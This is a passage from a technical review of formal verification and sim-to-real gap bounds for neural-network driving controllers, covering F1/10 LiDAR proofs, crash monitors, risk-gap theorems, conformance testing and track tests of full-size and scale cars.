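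This design handles the environment's faults separately from the driving, so an engineer could train one controller in simulation and add a different denoiser for each building. However, each building needs its own recordings.

For the proof, the researchers joined the denoiser to their learned fault model, the classifier that predicts which rays go missing at each position. The verified loop was

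position → clean scan → scan with missing rays → repaired scan → steering → next position.

Verisig proved that the car gets round the right turn without crashing from anywhere in a 20-centimetre range of starts. This is the only completed proof for this car that includes missing rays. The range was split into 8,236 pieces, which took 2.8 years of processor time to verify, or about eleven days if all 95 of the server's cores had been busy throughout. Some pieces were unfinished after 24 hours, and the researchers had to split them further, in places to a thousandth of a millimetre. Analysing the neural networks took 42% of the time, compared with 11% when Ivanov and colleagues verified the same controller alone.

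The proof covers only the faults that the classifier predicts, a much narrower set than "any five missing rays". At a given position and heading, the classifier always removes the same rays, as fixed panels in a particular hallway might. The version used in the proof classified every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans. In the other 13%, the real fault differed from the modelled one, so the proof doesn't cover the car's response to it. The denoiser also learned from the same 115 recordings as the classifier, so the two could share errors.

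The choice of controller made the task easier. This one had been safe in nine of ten real runs in the uncovered hallway, and in 92% of simulated runs with the fault model and no denoiser, so the denoiser only had to prevent crashes in the remaining 8% of simulated runs. Repairing the scans of the DDPG controller that crashed in all ten uncovered runs, and was safe in only 29% of simulated ones, would be more informative. Waite and colleagues left an experiment on the real car to future work. Testing the same controller with and without the denoiser in the uncovered hallway would show whether 2.8 processor-years of computation had made the real car any safer.

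### Blending two planners

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel limited what the neural network controls. Their simulated F1TENTH car runs two conventional controllers at once. Pure Pursuit steers towards a point on a racing line computed in advance, and Gap Follow steers towards open space in the LiDAR scan. Thirty times a second, a small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the car carries out the blend

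command = (1 − α) × Pure Pursuit + α × Gap Follow.

The network takes ten summary values as input, such as the car's speed, the curve of the racing line and the clearance ahead. Its output is used only while the car is closing in on another car, and α is 0 otherwise. A separate check stops the car if the clearance becomes too small or the sensor data too old.

The car learned on one track and had to overtake a slower car on another. With a clean sensor, the blended controller succeeded in all ten runs. A planner that simulated up to 17 steering choices and checked each against the scan succeeded in nine and ran out of time in the other. The blended controller averaged 32 milliseconds to compute a command, compared with 24 for the planner, but its slowest command took 47 milliseconds, compared with 62 for the planner. Both worst cases exceed the 33 milliseconds between commands.

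Elgouhary and El-Wakeel then corrupted the scans with 5 centimetres of noise and a 200-millisecond delay, and replaced 30% of them with the scan before. In up to 40% of scans, they also set 12% of the forward rays to 10 centimetres. Over 30 runs at each setting, the blended controller's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the planner's. They suggest that the blended controller's summary values and smoothed blending make it less sensitive to single false readings.

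These false readings are too short, while missing rays give readings that are too long, so the result may not carry over. Gap Follow would treat a missing ray as open space and could steer the car straight at the shiny panel. The clearance check would fail to stop the car for the same reason. Missing rays would not affect Pure Pursuit in the simulator, which supplies the car's position directly. A real car often works out its position from the LiDAR, so missing rays could affect both controllers.

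### Warning of a crash half a second ahead

If a controller can't be made robust, a monitor may still detect when the controller is about to fail. Lin and colleagues built a monitor for a simulated car driven by one of the 2020 DDPG controllers. A neural network takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five, which cover half a second. The monitor raises an alarm if the car might come within 30 centimetres of a wall in that time.

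Since the prediction may be wrong, the monitor adds a safety margin based on its recent errors, using a form of conformal prediction that adapts as conditions change. If the true clearance is worse than the margin allowed for, the monitor becomes more cautious. Otherwise, it relaxes slightly. It aims for a large enough margin 90% of the time, but this is guaranteed only over long runs. The guaranteed rate, averaged over T steps, is at least 0.9 − 21/T, which is only about 52% for a seven-second run monitored from the fifteenth step.

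When five rays were missing, the first version of the monitor failed to predict nearly half of the violations. Lin and colleagues then retrained the predictor on cases it had got badly wrong.

| Monitor, five missing rays | Recall (share of violations it predicted) | Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 steps |
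| With the adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 steps |
| With the margin and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 steps |

Retraining raised precision from 0.61 to 0.79 when the fault was noise of up to a metre, but lowered it when rays were missing. The researchers say this is because fewer of the predictions with missing rays were wrong enough to be chosen as new training cases. The predictor therefore improved less, and the monitor needed a wider margin, which caused more false alarms.

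The monitor receives a perfect map and the car's exact position, speed and heading, so the missing rays affect the controller but not the monitor. A real car wouldn't have such exact information, so its monitor would need a position estimate that doesn't depend on the faulty LiDAR, perhaps from wheel and motion sensors.

At top speed, the 2020 car covers 1.2 metres in half a second. To stop within that distance, it must brake at 2.4 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, which its tyres should manage on a dry floor. Cutting the throttle isn't enough, because in the dynamics model the car would roll on for 1.47 metres and hit a wall straight ahead. At full steering it could turn by 41 degrees instead, but its scan has failed, so it couldn't detect which way was clear. The steering network can't brake, so a separate program would have to take over the throttle.

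About one alarm in four would stop the car unnecessarily. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance in an empty hallway but could cause a collision in traffic. The warning would also be too short for a fast car to stop. The car in the CARLA braking studies could decelerate at 7.93 metres per second squared at most, so after half a second of braking from 30 metres per second, it would still be travelling at about 26 metres per second.

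## Can the gap between model and real car be bounded?

Researchers have bounded the gap, but so far only for simpler robots or between two simulators, and only for the conditions in which they collected their data. No published bound appears to cover the real F1/10 car. All of these methods rely on the fact that if the real car's path never differs from the modelled path by more than a distance D, and the modelled car always stays more than D from the walls, the real car can't hit a wall.

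The 2020 proofs leave some room for such a gap because they keep the modelled car at least 30 centimetres from the walls. If the real car is treated as a point, as in the model, and starts from an allowed position, it can crash only if its path strays at least 30 centimetres from the modelled one. If it stays within 20 centimetres of that path, for example, it has at least 10 centimetres to spare. It is hard to show in advance that D is small.

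### The risk-gap theorem

Cleaveland and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem that allows for random starts and sensor noise. A run's shortfall is the clearance the car is required to keep minus the smallest distance it kept from the walls. A shortfall of −5 centimetres means the car had 5 centimetres to spare.

Moving a car by D changes its distance from a wall by at most D. A real run's shortfall can therefore exceed that of the matching modelled run by at most D, which leads to the theorem:

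R(real shortfall) ≤ R(modelled shortfall) + D.

R is a risk measure, a rule that summarises the shortfalls of many runs in one number. The theorem holds for any R that meets two conditions: larger shortfalls never lower the risk, and adding a constant to every shortfall adds the same constant to the risk.

One such measure is value-at-risk, which at the 90% level is the smallest number that at least 90% of runs do not exceed. A value of −5 centimetres means that at least 90% of runs have 5 centimetres or more to spare. Value-at-risk does not measure how bad the remaining runs are, so Cleaveland and colleagues also used conditional value-at-risk, roughly the average shortfall in the worst 10% of runs.

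The theorem doesn't supply D. One way to calculate it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The bound then follows a rule of the form

D(t + 1) = a D(t) + b,

where a combines the sensitivities of the car, the LiDAR and the network, and b allows for noise. Such bounds can grow very quickly. With a = 1.1 and b = 1 centimetre, D reaches 79 metres after the 70 decisions of a seven-second run. The exact LiDAR formulas don't even have a Lipschitz constant near a corner, because a reading jumps when its ray switches walls.

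D stops growing if the controller keeps runs with slightly different disturbances close together, a property called incremental input-to-state stability. Few people would expect an ordinary neural-network controller to have this property without a proof. The remaining option is to run both systems many times and measure how far apart their paths get.

### Six controllers and three LiDAR models

Cleaveland and colleagues tried this measurement in simulation. They trained six new controllers for the F1/10 car, three with DDPG and three with TD3, and tested each with three models of the car's 21-ray LiDAR.

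The clean model used the exact formulas plus a little random noise. The missing-ray model removed five randomly chosen rays at the start of each run and kept them missing until the end. The third model, a GAN trained on the real car's 2020 scans, produced a scan for any position and heading. The researchers simulated the right turn 50,000 times for each controller with each LiDAR model, or 900,000 times in all.

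Each figure in the table is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the value-at-risk at the 90% level, in centimetres. With 50,000 runs, the researchers obtained this bound by taking the shortfall that about 91.6% of runs did not exceed, instead of 90%.

| Controller | Clean model | Five missing rays | GAN trained on real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG 64) | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 (TD3 64) | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
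| 3 (DDPG 128) | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 4 (DDPG 64) | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 (TD3 128) | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 (TD3 64) | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

By this measure, all six controllers were safe on the clean model and none was safe on the other two. Controller 6 rose from second-worst on the clean model to best on the GAN model. Controller 1 was best on the clean model, though only 0.02 centimetres ahead of controller 4, and worst on the GAN model, so choosing a controller by its clean results would have been worse than picking one at random.

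The theorem does not rule out such a reversal, because it guarantees that two controllers keep their order only if their risks on the first model differ by at least 2D. The largest difference on the clean model was 5.4 centimetres, so D would have to be below 2.7 centimetres to guarantee even that one comparison.

The missing-ray model was a better guide to the GAN results, especially for risk beyond the 90% level. With missing rays, controller 4 had the lowest value-at-risk, at 2.6 centimetres, but its conditional value-at-risk was 10.6 centimetres, so its worst runs were much worse than the 90% level. Controllers 5 and 6 had lower conditional value-at-risk than controller 4, and they also did better on the GAN model. All three TD3 controllers had lower risks on the GAN model than any of the DDPG controllers, which agrees with the pattern on the real car in the uncovered hallway.

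### Why the bound was too loose

To test the theorem, Cleaveland and colleagues started the car from the same random position with the missing-ray model and with the GAN model, and recorded the largest difference between the two paths. They did this 5,000 times for each controller. Each controller's largest difference was between 2.6 and 2.9 metres, and adding it to the controller's missing-ray risk gave bounds of 2.7 to 3.0 metres.

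They obtained tighter bounds by treating D as a random quantity and adding its risk instead of its maximum:

R(real shortfall) ≤ R(modelled shortfall) + R(D).

In this test, the missing-ray simulator stood in for the model and the GAN simulator for the real car. The table compares the resulting bounds with the risks measured directly on the GAN simulator, in centimetres.

| Controller | Value-at-risk, measured | Value-at-risk, bound | Conditional value-at-risk, measured | Conditional value-at-risk, bound |
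|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 202 | 16.7 | 235 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 183 | 12.1 | 253 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 157 | 18.4 | 206 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 159 | 15.2 | 223 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 94 | 10.6 | 175 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 81 | 10.3 | 163 |

The bounds are all correct, in that none is below the measured risk, but they are too loose to show that the car is safe. The hallway is 1.5 metres wide, so the required clearance from the walls must be less than 75 centimetres. A car that hits a wall falls short of that clearance by less than 75 centimetres, so even the smallest bound, 81 centimetres, does not rule out a crash.

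Cleaveland and colleagues see some practical value in the bounds because the bounds correctly identify the two least risky controllers. This is fair for the value-at-risk bounds, which also put controller 1 last. But the formula with R(D) requires that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, and value-at-risk doesn't have this property in general. If 90% of runs stay below one limit and 90% below another, as few as 80% may stay below both. The value-at-risk bounds are therefore guaranteed for only 80% of runs. Conditional value-at-risk has this property, and its bounds start at 1.63 metres.

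The bounds are probably so loose partly because D counts every difference in position, including harmless ones. If one car stops against a wall while the other drives on, the distance between them grows by 24 centimetres per decision, even though the first car's shortfall no longer changes.

The test also gives little evidence about the real hallway, because it compared two simulators. Cleaveland and colleagues checked the GAN by feeding its scans and real scans to the controllers and comparing the steering commands. On a scale from −15 to 15, the average shift needed to turn one set of commands into the other was 0.9 to 2.4 for the GAN, 2.0 to 7.6 for the clean model and 2.0 to 7.9 for the model with missing rays. The GAN was clearly the most realistic of the three, but the comparison used only the first three seconds of each real run, before the turn, and the scans came from the same recordings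 that had trained the GAN.

Repeating the test with the real car would be hard because it needs pairs of runs with the same start and the same random events, and nobody can reproduce a real sensor's noise exactly in a simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone with enough real runs to estimate D could use them to calculate the real risk directly. They left the gap to the real car for future work.

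Their other example, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, went better. They tested four controllers on a simplified model and in a detailed physics simulator. The same two controllers were the least risky in both, and the same one was the riskiest. The controllers' risks differed by up to 8 metres on the simplified model, and switching to the detailed simulator raised most of them by only about 2 metres. Still, the bounds were too loose to show that any controller was safe, although three of the four were safe in the detailed simulator at the 90% level.

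### Measuring the gap on real robots

Measuring the gap over one short step, instead of a whole run, avoids having to match random events. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this with two real robots in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They drove each robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next state with a simple model's prediction. They repeated this N times and took the largest error as the bound.

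With 600 trials, the researchers can be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 99.5% of errors. Suppose that more than a share ε of all possible errors exceed the bound. Then none of the N trials produced one of those errors, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 600 and ε = 0.5%, this probability is 5%.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials used to measure the gap | 600 | 100 |
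| Share of errors covered, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Length of one step in the model | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Successful runs on the real robot | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The wheeled robots belong to the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. Akella and colleagues collected 2,400 observations there and used the first 600 to compute the bound. They then checked the bound against the full set and confirmed that it was large enough.

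They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the model and looked for a controller that coped with it. Each controller had to cross hundreds of randomly generated obstacle courses, which for the wheeled robot included three other moving robots. They tried at least ten versions before accepting one that, with 95% confidence, would succeed in at least 99% of simulated courses. They then ran these controllers on the real robots without further tuning, and every run succeeded.

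This is the best result so far for a gap measured on hardware, although the number of runs is small. With 40 successes out of 40, the true failure rate could still be almost 9%, and with 10 out of 10 it could be 31%. Akella and colleagues also didn't test any controllers that hadn't been through the procedure, so their results can't show how much the measured gap contributed.

A guarantee for each step also gives a much weaker guarantee for a whole run. If each step has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, independently of the others, only 37% of runs stay within it for all 200 steps. At the four-legged robot's 97%, almost no runs do. The simulated disturbance also changed direction at random from step to step, so much of it cancelled out. A real robot with a worn wheel might drift the same way at every step, so errors that are each within the bound could add up and take it somewhere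 the simulation never did.

Akella and colleagues could read their robots' true states, so they measured errors in motion but not in perception. On the racing car, perception is the larger problem. The car's steering range limits the effect of a faulty scan. At top speed, one wrong decision can change the heading by at most 16 degrees compared with the right one. This bound is certain, but it grows to about 65 degrees after four decisions, which is enough to put the car into a wall.

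### Gaps that depend on the state and the command

A single number has to cover the largest error anywhere. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced it with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which can be small in some states and large in others. If the model predicts f(x, u) as the next state for state x and command u, the true next state must lie within

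f(x, u) ± γ(x, u).

To find γ, they choose sample states so that every state is within a small distance ε of one of them. From each sample state, they run the model and a detailed simulator for one step with every possible command and record the difference. An optimisation program then fits the smallest function of a chosen form that lies above all the recorded differences. They add an allowance Lε for the states between the samples, where L limits how fast the difference and the fitted function can change.

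The guarantee that Sangeerth and colleagues describe as "100% correctness" depends on L, which they estimate from data. It fails if the difference changes faster somewhere than it did in their samples. They also assume that the detailed simulator closely matches reality. They tested the method in simulators, on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot.

The pendulum had to stay within a range of angles. A controller designed with the plain model let the simulated pendulum leave this range, while one designed with the gap function kept it inside. But the second controller could guarantee this from fewer starting states, because some states that looked safe in the plain model were unsafe once the gap was included.

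The fitted function is too large if its chosen form poorly matches the real differences. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) therefore uses a neural network instead. The test robot, which could move sideways as well as forwards, hit an obstacle in the simulator when its controller did not account for the gap, and reached its target when the controller did. Collecting the data and fitting the network took about a day and a half.

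The bound was very cautious. The fitted gap in one direction was up to 11 centimetres per step, and the allowance for unsampled states and commands added about 20 more. The robot can move only 30 centimetres in that direction in a 0.3-second step. A controller can't reliably correct errors as large as the robot's movements, so the robot's success suggests the actual errors were much smaller than the bound.

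Detailed simulators often include random effects, such as sensor noise and motor delays. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran their TurtleBot controller 1,000 times from the same start, it still collided in 44 runs, despite being designed with the gap function. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) therefore repeated every one-step simulation 1,000 times and bounded the difference between the model and the simulator's average. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

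That is a clear improvement, though only for one starting point and one arrangement of obstacles. The formal guarantee holds with a probability of about 96% and covers only the robot's average path. A safe average path doesn't rule out collisions, because some runs may go too far left and others too far right.

The amount of data this method needs would be a serious obstacle on hardware. Covering all of the TurtleBot's states (two coordinates and a heading) as finely as the 2026 study describes takes at least five million samples. Simulating each of the 441 commands 1,000 times from every sample would take more than two trillion steps. A real robot that completed 100 steps per second without a break would need almost 700 years for that. The study reports only 8.7 hours of data collection on a desktop computer, so the researchers presumably took a shortcut, such as treating all positions in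 the room alike. All three studies leave tests on real systems to future work.

Gap functions would also be hard to apply to the racing car's LiDAR. The allowance Lε works only if the gap changes gradually, but when a ray goes missing, the reading jumps, and no value of L covers that jump.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing starts from recordings of the real system and enlarges the model until it can account for all of them. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines conformance for physical machines. Engineers run test cases, each with a known starting state and commands, and compute the model's reachable set for each. The model is reachset-conformant if these sets contain every measured output at every moment.

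Suppose a model predicts that a car will have travelled 2.40 metres after a certain time, but two recorded runs give 2.36 and 2.43. Adding 4 centimetres of uncertainty either way makes the model conformant with both runs. A verifier can then try to prove that the enlarged model is safe. If the real car always stays inside its reachable sets, the proof covers the real car too.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check a model's conformance to the real system only for the runs they have recorded, and no finite number of runs can prove that it always holds. The newest work adds a statistical guarantee for future runs.

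Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, let the user choose where uncertainty may enter the model, for example in the starting position, the motor commands or the sensor readings. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to set the size of each uncertainty so that the model accounts for every recorded run while the reachable sets stay small.

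If the model has d adjustable sizes and the engineers have n recorded runs, the enlarged model accounts for a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − d / (n + 1).

This works because at most d of the runs determine the result. The others already fit inside the model, so leaving them out would change nothing. A new run fails to fit only if it would have been one of the determining runs had it been included. If all n + 1 runs come from the same distribution, the chance of that is at most d in n + 1.

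For a pendulum model with five adjustable sizes, 500 recorded runs guarantee at least a 95% probability that the model covers a new run, with more than 99.9999% confidence. Raising that probability to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

Lützow and colleagues also tested the method on recordings from a real industrial robot arm. They built the model from 200 half-second segments, and it accounted for an average of 98% of new segments, compared with the guaranteed 97%. The calculation took about a second. However, the new segments came from the same 34 recorded movements, so the test shows only how well the model covers more data from those movements.

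They also compared different standards of conformance. The one described above requires the model to contain the machine's position at each moment, but not to reproduce any complete run. Suppose a model allows a car to be 10 centimetres left or right of the centre, but always has it switch sides by the next moment. A real car that stays on one side would match the model's positions at both moments, but none of its runs. Models fitted to this standard contained almost all new measurements moment by moment but reproduced none of the new runs. This weaker standard is enough for proving that a car never touches a wall, because a crash depends only on where the car is at some moment.

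Conformance testing suits the racing-car proofs better than the other methods because it produces an ordinary model with uncertainty that a verifier can analyse. But a model with one adjustable size for each of the 21 rays and each of the car's four state variables would need 499 runs for an average probability of 95%. The 120 real runs in the uncovered hallway would guarantee only 79%, and their recordings lack the car's true position.

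More runs would not solve the problem of missing rays, because the model would have to allow an error of several metres if even one recording had a missing ray, and that is too large for a useful proof. A useful model would have to describe where rays go missing, as the learned fault model of 2023 did, and use the adjustable sizes only for the smaller remaining errors.

### A new place needs new data

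Like conformal prediction, these statistical methods work only if future conditions resemble those of the recorded data. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. Akella and colleagues assume that their trials come from one fixed distribution. The GAN reproduces the reflections of one hallway.

In the F1/10 experiment, uncovering the reflective surfaces caused many more crashes. A bound measured with the surfaces covered could have held for every run in that condition and still failed once they were uncovered.

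Engineers could collect data in many buildings instead of one. The guarantee would then apply to a new building chosen at random from the same population, but each building, rather than each run, would count as one data point. By the calculation that Akella and colleagues use, covering 95% of buildings with 95% confidence requires data from 59 buildings, and the 2020 study used one. The guarantee would still not apply to a different kind of building, such as a shopping centre with glass walls if all the data came from office corridors.

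An engineer can avoid sampling by assuming a worst-case error. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) observe in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that one can always choose an error bound large enough to contain every error the system will meet, but that this makes the result more cautious. For a car with missing rays, a bound that large would probably make the result too cautious to prove safety.

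A car driving in a new place may be able to check whether a measured bound still holds. If it has an independent estimate of its position and a map of the walls, it can predict each LiDAR reading and compare it with the real one. If the error is larger than the bound, the proof no longer applies, and the car can slow down before the next corner.

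## What do tests on other vehicles, including full-size cars, show?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a closed-loop safety proof for a neural network that drives a full-size car from raw sensor data. The evidence from other vehicles comes from proofs about networks on their own, comparisons of simulated and real test runs, and safeguards that check a car's plans while it drives. Track tests suggest that simulation finds many real failures, but that some runs that pass in simulation turn out to be unsafe on the track.

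### Proofs for small robots

The 2024 experience report *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* describes an attempt that did not produce a verified network. Researchers at Maynooth University used a JetBot, a small robot with a camera, to take 385 pictures of a road made of Lego plates. They trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the centre of the track in 112-by-112-pixel greyscale images. They tried to prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate of the network's output changes by more than δ. This is an open-loop property, so even a complete proof would not have shown that the robot stays on the track.

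None of their tools proved it. One leading verifier would have needed changes to handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of a category. Of four others, two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". NNV did compute bounds, but for ε = 0.001 they allowed any horizontal coordinate from 9 to 107. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit camera records. The researchers take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive, but NNV's over-approximation may explain them instead. The researchers report no driving test.

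*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* got further with a much smaller network. The network takes seven LiDAR readings, has two layers of 16 neurons, and can only move a TurtleBot forward or turn it left or right. The researchers trained 780 networks that each reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. A verifier then searched for scans that would make the robot drive into an obstacle when it could have turned, or turn on the spot forever. It found a possible collision for 752 of the networks, and only two passed all six checks.

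The collision checks cover a single decision. To check for endless turning, the researchers had to link several decisions, which they did without modelling the room. The robot turns by 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighbouring rays, so each turn shifts the readings by one ray and adds only one new reading. The verifier could therefore check up to twelve decisions in a row, a full rotation. The method does not work once the robot moves forward, because all the distances then change.

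These proofs therefore cover the network's responses, not a whole drive. The checks are also strict, because a network fails if it mishandles one scan, even one the robot would rarely encounter. They were more thorough than the usual gradient-based search for bad inputs, which found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations.

### Do simulated failures recur on a real track?

The most direct evidence from a full-size car comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which reports tests of a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo software. "Formal" refers to the precise language used to define the scenario and the safety requirement. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The car's centre must stay more than 2.5 metres from the dummy's.

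The researchers built a digital copy of a test site in California and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying the dummy's timing and the point where it stopped. About 2% were unsafe. They ran seven versions at the real site: two unsafe, three safe but with settings close to those of unsafe versions, and two safe by a wide margin. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

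In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made a similar comparison with the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale car that steers by camera around an 11-metre track. They tested three network designs with 19 kinds of digital image corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five strengths. They ran each combination for one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track.

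| | Full-size Lincoln | Donkey Car, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures that also failed on the track | 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) | about 181 of 199 laps (91%) |
| Simulated successes that also succeeded on the track | 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) | 61 of 86 laps (71%) |

The Donkey Car's 91% is calculated from the published totals, which differ by two laps between tables. It is high partly because the corruptions were severe. They made 72% of all physical laps fail, so many laps that failed in the simulator would have failed on the track regardless of the simulator's result. The Lincoln was safe in most of its runs, so a simulated success was more likely to recur in the real car.

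A fairer way to judge the simulators is to compare how often the real cars failed after simulated failures and after simulated successes. The Lincoln was unsafe in 62.5% of runs after a simulated failure and in 7% after a simulated success. If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. The Donkey Car failed in 91% of laps after a simulated failure, but it still failed in 29% after a simulated success. Both simulators therefore gave useful information about real failures.

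With only eight runs, the Lincoln's true recurrence rate could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. In one version of the scenario, the minimum distance was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs on the track. In another, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Simulator results for the Donkey Car were especially misleading for changes in image brightness and contrast, with which 18 of 45 laps succeeded in the simulator but only 7 of 45 on the track. By contrast, adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the image calculated to push the steering to one side, were never more harmful on the real car than in the simulator. One network design kept the car on the road in all twelve physical laps but only four of twelve simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts these patterns.

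The Donkey Car study is only partly comparable with the F1/10 work because the researchers trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical track, each on images from its own environment. They therefore tested whether test results carry over from the simulator to the track, not whether a trained network does. The F1/10 controllers had the harder task of driving a real hallway after training only in simulation.

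The study also found that comparing only steering commands, a common shortcut, can make an inaccurate simulator look accurate. Without corruptions, the distributions of steering commands in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position on the track were not. Cleaveland and colleagues checked their GAN scans for the F1/10 car by comparing steering commands, so their result doesn't show that the car would follow the same path.

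Simulation can still reduce physical testing. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was in the simulator. If they had repeated only the more uncertain half of the successful simulated laps on the track, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours.

### What changes at full size

Fremont and colleagues tried to measure the gap between their simulator and the Lincoln. They simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the dummy's actual timing from the track. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that records the worst deviation in metres or seconds. They conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough for a guarantee to carry over to the car.

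The repeated simulations also differed from each other, by 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A verifier can treat an F1/10 controller as a fixed function from distances to a steering angle, but Apollo consists of separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, and their timing affects the result.

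The Lincoln's sensors also produced far more data. It had a LiDAR with 128 lasers, three cameras and satellite positioning. If each laser took a reading every 0.2 degrees, one rotation would give 230,400 distances, compared with 1,081 for a full scan on the F1/10 car and 41 for the largest scan in the proofs about that car.

These distances also depend on the car's tilt, which the flat hallway model leaves out. If a LiDAR is 2 metres above a level road, a laser pointing 1 degree downwards hits the road 115 metres ahead. If braking tips the car forward by half a degree, the same laser hits the road at 76 metres. An observation model would need the car's tilt, the slope of the road and the shape of everything nearby. Extra sensors could help with missing rays, because a camera may show a door frame where the LiDAR measures open space. But a verifier would then need a model of each sensor and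 of how the software combines them.

Speed makes steering errors more dangerous. For small angles, the bicycle model gives a sideways drift of

y = v² T² δ / (2L)

after a steering error δ, in radians, has lasted for T seconds at speed v in a car with wheelbase L.

| Car | Speed | Drift after one second of a 1-degree error |
|---|---|---|
| F1/10, wheelbase 0.45 m | 2.4 m/s | 11 cm |
| Full-size, wheelbase 3 m | 8.9 m/s (20 mph) | 23 cm |
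| Full-size, wheelbase 3 m | 30 m/s (67 mph) | 2.6 m |

The last figure is approximate because tyres slip at that speed and the bicycle model does not include slip. A proof for motorway driving would need equations for the tyres and road grip.

Other road users add the most cases to check. Pek, Koschi and Althoff count 63 variables for a scene with ten other road users and five lanes in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. With 20 possible values for each variable, that makes about 10⁸² situations. A verifier can check ranges of values instead of each situation, but the number of pieces grows in the same way if it splits every range. Ivanov and colleagues split only the car's sideways starting position in their F1/10 proofs.

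### Proofs for simulated road cars

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, proved bounds on steering in conditions they had never simulated. They trained four small networks to steer a Tesla in the CARLA simulator at a constant 20 miles per hour, two on a highway and two on an urban road. On each road, one network learned only from clear images, and the other also learned from images in fog, at night and in low sun.

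At points along each route, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from the same camera position, then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation gives a limit on how far the steering can move from its clear-weather value for any strength s. The researchers averaged this change over the whole route and compared it with a tolerance. The car has 67 centimetres of room on either side, and by the drift formula above, an error of 0.84 degrees would move it that far in 1.85 seconds. They fitted the 1.85 seconds to laps on the highway and used the same value for the urban road.

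The proof uses images from fixed points on the route, so it is not closed-loop and does not cover what the camera would see after the car had drifted. The car's motion enters the proof only through the tolerance, which depends on the fitted time.

Even so, the results mostly agreed with simulated driving. Excluding clear weather, where the change is zero by definition, there were twelve combinations of network and condition. The method certified five, and the car stayed in its lane in all of them, although in one it used the full 67 centimetres. In the seven that were not certified, the car left its lane five times. The urban road produced the most revealing cases, shown here as multiples of the tolerance.

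| Network and condition, urban road | Change at full strength | Worst change at any one strength | Worst change if strength varies along the road | Simulated laps at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | not needed | left the lane |
| Trained on clear images, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | not needed | left the lane |
| Trained on all conditions, fog | below 1 | below 1 | 1.18 | stayed in the lane |
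| Trained on all conditions, night | below 1 | below 1 | 1.21 | stayed in the lane |

Ghalan and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, which concern a single network. A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both fog and low sun, but the bound over all strengths rejected it in both. However, the car left its lane at full strength, where the average change was within the tolerance. A larger change in thinner fog cannot explain that failure. It seems more likely that the average did not reflect the problem.

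Averaging over a whole route can hide a serious local error. Suppose the steering is wrong by 8.4 degrees, ten times the tolerance, at five neighbouring points on the urban route and correct at the other 128. The average error is only 0.38 of the tolerance, but the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds. The researchers had first judged each network by its worst point, but that rejected some networks that drove well.

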